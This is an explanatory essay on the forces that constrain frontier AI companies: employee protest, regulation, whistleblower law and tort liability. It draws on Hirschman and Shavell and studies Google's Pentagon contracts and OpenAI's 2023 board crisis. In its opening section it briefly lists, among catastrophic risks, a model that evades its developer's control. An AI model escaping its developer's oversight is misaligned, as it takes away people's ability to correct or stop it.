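# What constrains frontier AI developers: employees, regulation, whistleblower law and liability

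## Four ways to constrain a company that builds frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. To train a model, engineers run a huge quantity of text and other data through it while an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, until it performs well. Because "most capable" is imprecise, statutes usually set a threshold based on the amount of computation. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company becomes a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous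 calendar year.

Four forces can make a company that builds frontier AI take more care to avoid harm than it would choose to: pressure from its employees, regulation, laws that protect whistleblowers, and lawsuits by the people it harms. The harms range from injury to a single user to what SB 53 defines as catastrophic risk, which is broadly a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. In such an incident, the model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control.

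### What outsiders can see

All four constraints depend on information, and most of it starts inside the company. Outsiders can't tell by looking at a data centre whether the model being trained there is harmless or dangerous. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it, and they can use it internally before any customer has access. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how developers might document that a system is safe, notes that developers have more information than regulators and have it earlier. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which would be hard to pass on even under a legal duty to share.

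California's legislature came to a similar view. According to the AGORA text, it found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. SB 53 closes only part of the gap. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from what they publish, and large developers send their summaries of the risks from internal use to a state office in confidence. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a dangerous capability could help an attacker. But it leaves the public, including anyone considering a lawsuit, with less information than the regulator, which in turn has less than the company.

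### Employees and whistleblowers

Employee influence is the pressure that staff put on their employer through objections, petitions, refusal to work or resignation, without relying on a legal right. Because these employees build the systems, they have early and detailed information and can act before any harm occurs. They can penalise the company by withdrawing their labour, which hurts it most when replacements are scarce. A public dispute can also embarrass the company.

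The employer can also sanction employees by dismissing them. Every US state except Montana defaults to at-will employment, under which either side may end a job at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. A company can usually dismiss an engineer, for example, for telling a manager that a product launch was a mistake.

Whistleblower law removes some of those reasons. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The report is a protected disclosure if its content, recipient and form meet a statute's requirements, which vary considerably between statutes. An employer who retaliates against a protected whistleblower by dismissing or demoting them, or by taking away their equity, may have to reinstate them and pay for their loss. The law can work before or after harm occurs. But it penalizes the retaliation, and the reported danger remains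 until a regulator, a court or the company's board acts.

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of the choice these employees face. People who think an organisation is getting worse can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Exit is the usual response in markets, where customers buy elsewhere and staff take other jobs. Managers learn from these losses that something is wrong, but not necessarily what. Voice gives managers more information, but it takes effort and may fail.

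Much of the book is about how exit and voice interfere with each other. Hirschman began with the Nigerian railways, which kept giving poor service even though shippers could switch to trucks. The customers who cared most about quality, and would have complained loudest, left first, and the railways could use public money to replace the lost revenue. Exit therefore weakened voice without putting much financial pressure on the railways. But voice also depends on the possibility of exit, because a credible threat to leave makes managers listen. Loyalty matters because it keeps people in place long enough to object, though those who stay can lose influence. Hirschman's example was officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed. Their colleagues came to treat them as the house dissenters and discounted their objections as predictable.

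An AI company is vulnerable to the same problem. The researchers most likely to resign over safety may be the ones whose objections had the most influence, and after they leave, the company hears fewer objections. If investors keep funding it and people keep applying for jobs, it may barely notice the departures.

### Regulation and liability

Regulation begins when a legislature sets a duty that applies whether or not anyone gets hurt. A regulator or an attorney general then enforces it with fines, orders to change a practice or, in some fields, a ban on selling the product. These officials rely on company filings, inspections and tips. In the United States, federal law can also override a state AI law without the state repealing it, which is called preemption. Since 1978, for example, a federal statute has barred states from regulating air fares.

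Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. A court imposes it after the harm, in a suit brought by the injured person or the surviving family. Their lawyers can demand internal documents from the company, so a lawsuit sometimes turns up information that no regulator had. Liability rules differ in what the plaintiff must prove to win damages.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist, for example, is liable only if they drove carelessly, such as by running a red light. Negligence is the usual rule, and according to a legal analysis in Lawfare, a company owes reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they are customers. Frontier developers can therefore be sued for negligence over physical harm and property damage without any new statute.

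Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm it causes however careful it was, as when a firm blasting rock with dynamite breaks a neighbour's window. Courts apply this rule mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as blasting and keeping pet tigers. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing frontier AI belongs among them.

Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller answer for injuries from a defective product. The owner of a new car whose brakes fail through a flaw in their manufacture can recover from the carmaker without showing that anyone there was careless. (Where the complaint is about the design itself, American courts often ask something closer to the negligence question, namely whether a reasonable alternative design existed.)

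Punitive damages are sums beyond the victim's loss, which a court may add when a defendant has behaved especially badly. In *Liability for Accidents*, the economist Steven Shavell (2005) justifies them by the chance that a defendant will escape liability, as a firm that dumps toxic waste at night might. If a firm pays for only one in four of the harms it causes, damages of four times the harm make its expected payment equal to the harm.

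An example from Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) shows how these rules affect a company that decides by comparing costs. An accident would cause a loss of 100, and taking more care costs more but makes the accident less likely. The two right-hand columns below extend his figures to show what the company expects to pay, first under negligence with moderate care as the legal standard, and then under strict liability when only half the victims sue.

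| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Total cost to society | Injurer's cost, negligence | Injurer's cost, strict liability, half of victims sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 13 | 3 | 8 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 14 | 6 | 10 |

Moderate care is best for society, because the step from moderate to high care costs 3 and prevents only 2 of expected loss. If every victim sues, strict liability makes the injurer bear the full cost to society, so the injurer chooses moderate care. Negligence leads to the same choice, because an injurer who takes moderate care pays nothing for accidents. But the injurer then bears a cost of only 3 for an activity that costs society 13, and will do too much of it. Negligence would therefore give an AI company whose precautions satisfy a court no reason to train or release fewer models. More worrying, the right-hand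 column shows that when half the victims do not sue, the injurer pays least by taking no care.

### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) names four factors that determine when a society should rely on lawsuits and when on rules set in advance: whether private parties or public authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

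Liability seems preferable to regulation when a company understands its risks far better than officials do, because the company chooses its own precautions and pays for any harm that results. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) describes a regulator that cannot see how much harm each firm might do and so sets one standard for all of them, fitted to the average. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Frontier developers certainly know more than officials do, but there are few of them and a regulator could look at each separately, which partly weakens the objection to a uniform standard.

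A developer can know more than the regulator and still not know enough. In Shavell's extension of the model, firms that underestimate their own risk take too little care even if they expect to pay for all the harm they cause. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, stresses how heavily society relies on developers to discover these risks, and regards liability as inadequate here and in some respects perverse. Liability could give a company a reason not to look very hard for dangers, because an engineer who writes one down creates evidence for a future plaintiff.

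Courts also have a knowledge problem. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) accepts lawsuits over how people deploy and use AI, but objects to using them to govern frontier development, because judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real standards. This is a good objection to negligence, where the court must decide how much care was right. It is weaker against strict liability, where, on Shavell's analysis, the court need only observe the harm.

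Liability is a weaker constraint on the largest harms because a company may be unable to pay for them. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award, and damages beyond its assets do not deter it. Shavell notes that this is common even among large firms. The thresholds in SB 53 illustrate how this could happen, since a company can qualify as large with half a billion dollars of revenue, while the property damage that makes a risk catastrophic starts at a billion. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds other influences that make developers less cautious, including a race for market share and overconfident founders. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the remedy he proposes, compulsory insurance against catastrophe. His list is still useful because Shavell assumes firms are perfectly rational, which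 real firms are not.

Developers are likely to escape lawsuits when harm is widely spread or hard to trace. An AI product can pass through several companies before it reaches the person it harms. Ball describes Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup sold using models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and it is far from obvious whom an injured user should sue. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) predicts "insurmountable accountability gaps" unless developers document their work thoroughly. "Insurmountable" seems too strong when a chatbot user still has a transcript of the conversations, but more accurate for a cyberattack by someone who had help from a model and left no trace of which one. Ramakrishnan would help plaintiffs by adding to negligence law a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability, which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed.

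Liability has the advantage on the remaining factor, administrative cost. Shavell (2012) observes that regulators check compliance whether or not harm occurs, while courts examine a company's care only after harm has happened. This saves a lot of inspection when accidents are rare. But there are only a few frontier developers to inspect, so the saving is modest, and it does not seem worthwhile if the accident that triggers the inquiry kills thousands of people.

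In Shavell's 1983 model, the best policy usually combines regulation and liability. The regulator sets a standard somewhat lower than it would need if it acted alone, and the fear of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous firms to exceed it. Once firms are too poor to pay damages or too unlikely to be sued, the combination stops helping, and regulation alone must control the risk. Liability seems able to constrain a frontier developer for some harms but not others. The developer can pay for an injury to one identifiable user, and the user's family can find it. After a catastrophe, it may be unable to pay and victims may be unable to find it, so the case for setting rules in advance is much stronger, even though officials know less than the company they regulate.

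### What to ask of each case

Shavell treats the firm as a single decision-maker. A real company has researchers who see a worrying test result, executives who decide whether to release the model, and directors who can replace the executives. Hirschman's theory of exit and voice concerns what such people communicate to each other, and what they sometimes fail to. Together, the two theories suggest four questions about any attempt to restrain a frontier developer.

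1. Who knew of the danger? It may have been a few engineers, the management, a regulator, or nobody until someone was hurt.
2. Who had the power to act? Often the people who knew could only object, and the people who could stop the company heard late or not at all.
3. What would defiance have cost the company? A fine matters in proportion to revenue, and a mass resignation in proportion to how hard the staff would be to replace.
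4. Did the constraint last? A company that gives way to a petition can change its mind once the signatories have left, but to be rid of a statute it needs the help of a legislature or a court.

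## Google's employees and military AI, 2018 to 2026

### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to supply AI tools to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018, and employees began circulating a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported in early April that the letter had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers. The Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter* gives a count of nearly 4,000.

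The signatories wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked Pichai to cancel Maven and to adopt a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a company meeting. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'* reports that a spokesman said most people had signed before the company could explain the work, which it later called "non-offensive". The software would only interpret video, though better interpretation could help the military aim its strikes.

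By mid-May, about a dozen employees were resigning in protest, Fortune (2018) reported. On 1 June, Greene told her staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019 and that the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Android Authority (2018). Six days later, Google published its AI Principles, in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

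The petitioners didn't get everything they wanted. Google worked on Maven until the contract ended, and The Intercept (2018) reported that it had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts. *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing* (2018), by an outside researcher who had signed a letter supporting the employees, pointed out that Google still meant to work with the military. The change the employees won at Google apparently didn't alter what the Pentagon did. Maven continued under Palantir, a software company with a large defence business. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the military has since used Maven to select targets in the Iran conflict, with support from Anthropic's Claude.

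### Why the protest worked

The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* values the Maven contract at a few million dollars, a trivial amount for Google. Giving it up probably cost Google more than that because, as Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) explained, the contract was part of Greene's push to sell cloud services to the government. But Google limited its losses by keeping other military work open.

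Software engineers were also in short supply in 2018. A dozen resignations could not have done much harm to a company with tens of thousands of employees, but more people might have followed, or graduates might have applied elsewhere. Newspapers covered the dispute for three months, which made that threat more credible, and Greene's reported remark about the backlash suggests that the publicity mattered a good deal. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, a DeepMind researcher described this kind of leverage to Nolan (2026) as indirect, a matter of "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough".

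Finally, Pichai could grant the main request by himself, without a new law or agreement from competitors. The government that received the July 2026 petition on pacing AI could not act alone in the same way, because the petition called for an international effort. It is hard to tell from one case which of these conditions mattered most, but nearly all of them had changed by 2026.

### Nimbus and the end of the weapons pledge

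Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government under a contract called Project Nimbus. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the tools also go to Israel's military and its main weapons manufacturers. In April 2024, employees who wanted Google to drop the contract held sit-ins at its offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the head of Google's cloud business. Google dismissed 28 people within days and others the following week, about 50 in all by the organisers' count. The company said it had confirmed that each of them took part in disruptive activity, but the organisers said some had been bystanders.

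This response was much harsher than the one in 2018, but the two protests aren't directly comparable, since signing a letter doesn't stop anyone else from working. Google had also made protest harder to organise. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company responded to that episode by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

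In February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". The pledge had lasted less than seven years. Because it was voluntary, management could withdraw it without asking a court, a regulator or the people who had campaigned for it. By then Google had much more military business to protect, including a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract it had won in December 2022. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched an internal AI service that runs on Gemini.

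Google still showed some restraint in February 2026, when it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after advancing in the competition. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but The Next Web cites records, seen by Bloomberg, that show the decision followed an internal ethics review. The 2018 protest may have helped create a culture in which such a review could still stop a weapons project, though management could overrule the review next time.

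### The letters of 2026

That same month, Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models unless the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from a deal and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", ordering the military and all defence contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

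Employees at other companies took Anthropic's side. More than 100 Google AI staff wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits on Gemini, The Decoder reported. A joint letter by Google and OpenAI staff, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked the leaders of both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The signatories therefore accepted some military work, which the Maven petitioners had not.

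Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on the joint letter on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. Some employees of both companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. But nobody organised a mass threat to resign like the one OpenAI's staff made in November 2023.

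OpenAI signed a classified contract in February anyway. It then faced dissent from staff, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Pressure from employees may partly explain his response, though customers were complaining too.

Hundreds of Google employees made a broader request in a letter to Pichai on 27 April, asking him to refuse all classified work. Classified networks are cut off from the internet, so Google can't see what the military asks its models or does with the answers. The signatories concluded that nobody could check a promise about how the models would be used. The Next Web counted more than 580 signatures, including those of over 20 directors and vice-presidents, and The Decoder counted more than 600. A DeepMind researcher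 later told Beatrice Nolan that the total had reached about 1,000.

Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. on the day of the letter, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Pentagon may now use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement includes a statement that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States, or autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, says this statement is not legally binding, so using the system for those purposes would not breach the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center adds that "appropriate" oversight need not involve a human between identifying a target and firing at it.

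The agreement also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making" and requires it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). On the published evidence, Google's staff got weaker terms than OpenAI's staff did. Bullock cautions that OpenAI has released only a small part of its contract, and that other clauses might undermine the assurances.

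Roughly 4,000 employee signatures stopped a Google contract in 2018, but roughly 1,000 failed to stop one in 2026. The smaller number partly explains the failure, but some employees had not heard of the letter because Google never clearly told them it was negotiating. Refusing had also become much riskier for the company. Anthropic's experience had just shown what the Pentagon might do to a company that said no. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, so Google could point to them when its own staff complained.

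The job market had also worsened. Former and current employees told Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. People who fear for their jobs are poorly placed to threaten to quit. In July 2026 more than 4,500 Google workers demanded protection from layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026). That is several times the number who signed the letter about classified work.

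### Who should decide on military use

Google's management says it is right to supply the military. Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies" (quoted from the Financial Times in *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*, 2026). Another memo said that Google "proudly" works with the US military.

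The wider argument for this position is about who has the authority to decide. Voters can remove a government whose use of force they dislike, and courts can rule against it, but nobody elected Google's engineers, many of whom are not American citizens. If they could block a lawful operation, in practice Google's executives could too, and it isn't obvious that a democracy is safer when a technology company chooses which of the country's military operations to support.

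This seems to me a good argument against a staff veto over operations, but a weaker one for signing any particular contract. A company that declines a contract leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, as it did with Maven. The argument also depends on elected representatives having decided the question, but Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI. Some uses that alarm the employees are lawful only because legislators have not addressed them. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that agencies can buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance. Voters also can't judge uses of AI that the government keeps secret.

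### What labour law protects

An American employee who objects to a military contract has less legal protection than one who objects to a pay cut. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 bars most private employers from punishing employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. The Act excludes supervisors and managers, so many of the directors and vice-presidents who signed the April letter probably had no protection under it.

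Whether the Act covers a protest about a product depends largely on how closely the complaint relates to the employees' own work. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. The technicians were in a contract dispute with the station, but the leaflets did not mention it. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, denied protection to two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in their nursing home, because they were concerned about the residents rather than their own working conditions.

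On that reasoning, a petition about how the Pentagon selects targets may not be protected. A demand that Google not discipline engineers who refuse to work on targeting has a better chance, because it concerns their own duties. The method of protest also matters. The Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that a company could dismiss strikers who had seized its buildings, and that precedent could count against a sit-in. Some of the dismissed Nimbus protesters took their case to the Board, where both the subject and the method of their protest were obstacles.

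This helps explain why a third of those who signed the April 2026 letter withheld their names, citing fear of retaliation. Google says it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

### Resignations and the DeepMind union

Several researchers resigned from Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Gemini. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, spent two months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal and left after he failed to get safeguards added, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori resigned in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was inadequate for military and classified settings, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

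Liguori had been helping to organise a union, so the campaign lost a member when she left, much as Hirschman's theory would predict. But leaving also let her speak more freely. She publicised an unusually broad non-disparagement clause in DeepMind's employment contracts, which barred researchers from criticising the company for life. Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). The labour newsletter writer Ariella Steinhorn reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that Google is also looking to amend existing employment contracts. That would be a real concession, but it would not change the military contracts.

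The union campaign became public in May 2026, when members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition. Only existing members could vote. The CWU and another union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 London employees. The workers wanted Google to restore its weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body, let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds, and end the American and Israeli militaries' use of its AI.

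Google rejected voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service (Reuters, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). If the talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can force an employer to recognise them. In November Google agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right of access (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). On 1 December Steinhorn reported that a recognition vote among 1,200 DeepMind employees was coming soon, but gave no date.

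Even if the unions win recognition, they may not get to bargain over military work. DeepMind's management argues that negotiations would cover only matters such as holiday pay and hours. Management is mostly right about what the law can compel, because compulsory recognition in Britain normally covers only pay, hours and holidays. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for bargaining on those same subjects. The unions could bargain over anything else only if Google agreed.

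Google might agree if it feared losing its researchers. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is so worried about attrition that it has had no layoffs in years. A current employee was less hopeful and told the BBC that people early in their careers could replace those who leave. A strike would test which of them is right, but British law protects strikers only when their dispute is mainly about employment matters. Liguori thinks Google could not tolerate a strike, but she told Steinhorn she was not saying one was close.

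## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, partly over concerns about safety. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and the board took Altman back five days after dismissing him. OpenAI's staff had far more influence than the Google employees who had made their company more cautious over Project Maven, but used it to remove directors whose job was to restrain the company.

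### The board and its powers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power, but the non-profit's board kept control of the whole organisation. In principle the directors could put the mission ahead of profit, even at great expense to investors. A majority could remove any other director without warning and could also dismiss the chief executive.

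Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, had no seat on the board. It had a say over "Major Decisions" such as mergers and changes to the company's structure, according to court documents reviewed by GeekWire. The board did not consult Microsoft about removing Altman.

By late 2023 OpenAI's board had six directors. Three worked at the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three came from outside: Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Sutskever later testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it became feasible only after a series of directors left and the majority of the remaining board was not obviously friendly to Altman.

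### Five days

The four directors voted unanimously to fire Altman and told him at noon on Friday 17 November. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours, as did the head of research and a few other researchers. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. She had learned of the plan only the night before, and she told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

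By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

The staff letter followed on Monday. Its signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and asked them to resign, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft if the directors stayed. About 745 of 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever.

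The board held out at first. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that directors were prepared to test whether employees would really quit, while investors explored legal action against the board. But late on Tuesday OpenAI announced Altman's return, under a new board of D'Angelo, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

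### What the board said, and when

On the day it dismissed Altman, the board said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI declined to say what he had been less than candid about.

In a May 2024 podcast interview covered by Fortune (2024), Toner said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright to the board. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman answered in a court filing that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he conceded that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release.

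Much of the remaining evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million. He claimed that its leaders had abandoned the non-profit mission to enrich themselves and Microsoft. At the trial, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo for the other directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AI, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" (Fortune, 2026), but a pattern that included resistance to the board's oversight.

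Sutskever said in a deposition that most or all of the screenshots in his 52-page memo came from Murati, and that he had not checked her accounts with other people he named. He called the board's process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The secrecy may have been sensible, but it left the staff unprepared for the dismissal, and the directors then gave them very little reason to accept it. A law firm hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but it released no written report.

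No court has settled who was right. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims. One claim was against Microsoft, and Musk had sought $150 billion in damages, payable to a charitable trust, Fortune (2026) reported. The jurors never reached the merits, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains. The remaining evidence is sworn testimony from people with a stake in the story and internal messages that Musk's lawyers selected to support his case.

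### Why the threat beat the board

The directors could decide who ran OpenAI but couldn't stop employees from leaving. A threat to resign is usually weak because most people need another job to go to, but Microsoft gave OpenAI's employees that option over a weekend. Nadella later confirmed an estimate that absorbing the team would cost about $25 billion in pay and unvested equity, or roughly $32 million for each of the 770 employees.

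Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News. He testified that the board never gave him a clear explanation, and he called its handling of the affair "amateur city".

Toner said that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat to leave, and that it changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the mission (Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The second effect seems to me more important. By Sutskever's account, Toner had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. That position is defensible for a non-profit that exists to protect humanity from dangerous AI. But holding out might have destroyed OpenAI without slowing AI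 development, because staff who moved to Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, would have gone on building much the same systems with no non-profit board overseeing them.

The directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, but it did not happen. Sutskever opposed the merger. He voted to reinstate Altman, a move he described in testimony as "a Hail Mary," because he feared that the instability would destroy the company.

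The staff may have been bluffing. Wccftech reported that current and former employees had told Business Insider that most people didn't want to work for Microsoft and that the threat was a tactic to get Altman back. The letter's wording is consistent with that, since "may choose to resign" did not commit anyone to leaving. But the directors could only find out by letting the deadline pass, and if they had guessed wrong, they could not have rebuilt the company.

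### Why so many people signed

Loyalty to Altman is part of the explanation. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. This was apparently before Microsoft's public offer and before there was a letter to sign. Several senior researchers resigned on the Friday, without waiting to see who would follow. Two employees said publicly that they were risking their right to stay in the United States, which depended on their jobs.

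Employees could distrust the board without liking Altman. PYMNTS reported that the signatories complained the directors had never provided evidence for their allegations. An employee who had seen only the board's short statement could reasonably conclude that four people had wrecked the company for no good reason. Sutskever also signed, and he can hardly have done so because he trusted Altman, since he had written the memo accusing Altman of lying.

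Some employees also told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. Toner goes further, saying that people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She lost her seat because of the letter, so she has a reason to prefer this explanation to the possibility that staff simply disagreed with her. Still, once more than 90% of the company had publicly asked for Altman's return, anyone who hadn't signed was easy to notice, and he might soon be their boss again.

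OpenAI's employees also had a financial interest in Altman's return. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer, in which employees of the private company could sell their shares to investors, at a valuation of $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and Fortune (2023) judged it "as good as dead" without Altman. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO", but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake", as quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*.

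A hypothetical engineer who held 0.01% of OpenAI had a stake worth $8.6 million at the tender price. She had already earned half of it, the vested equity, and the other half would vest if she stayed. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate covered unvested equity, so the table is based on the assumption that her vested half would have had no protection.

| Outcome | Vested half | Unvested half | Total |
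|---|---|---|---|
| Altman returns and the tender goes ahead | $4.3m, some of it saleable for cash | $4.3m | $8.6m |
| OpenAI collapses, Microsoft matches unvested equity | 0 | $4.3m | $4.3m |
| OpenAI collapses, Microsoft doesn't match | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A collapse would therefore have cost her between $4.3 million and $8.6 million. That assumes her stake would have become worthless, which is the extreme case because OpenAI's technology would still have been worth something. Some investors considered writing their holdings down to nothing, but South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that this looked like a way to put pressure on the board. The gain from survival was also larger than anyone could have known at the time. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 SoftBank offered to buy employees' shares at a valuation of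 $157 billion. At that valuation, the same stake would have been worth about $15.7 million if no new shares had diluted it.

Equity gave an engineer a strong reason to want the letter to succeed but a weaker reason to sign it, since one name among 745 made almost no difference to the outcome and she would have kept her equity either way. Loyalty, anger at the board or fear of standing out probably did more to get nearly all employees to sign. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity. The motives also reinforced each other, because someone who believed in OpenAI's mission and someone who wanted to sell shares both needed the company to survive the week.

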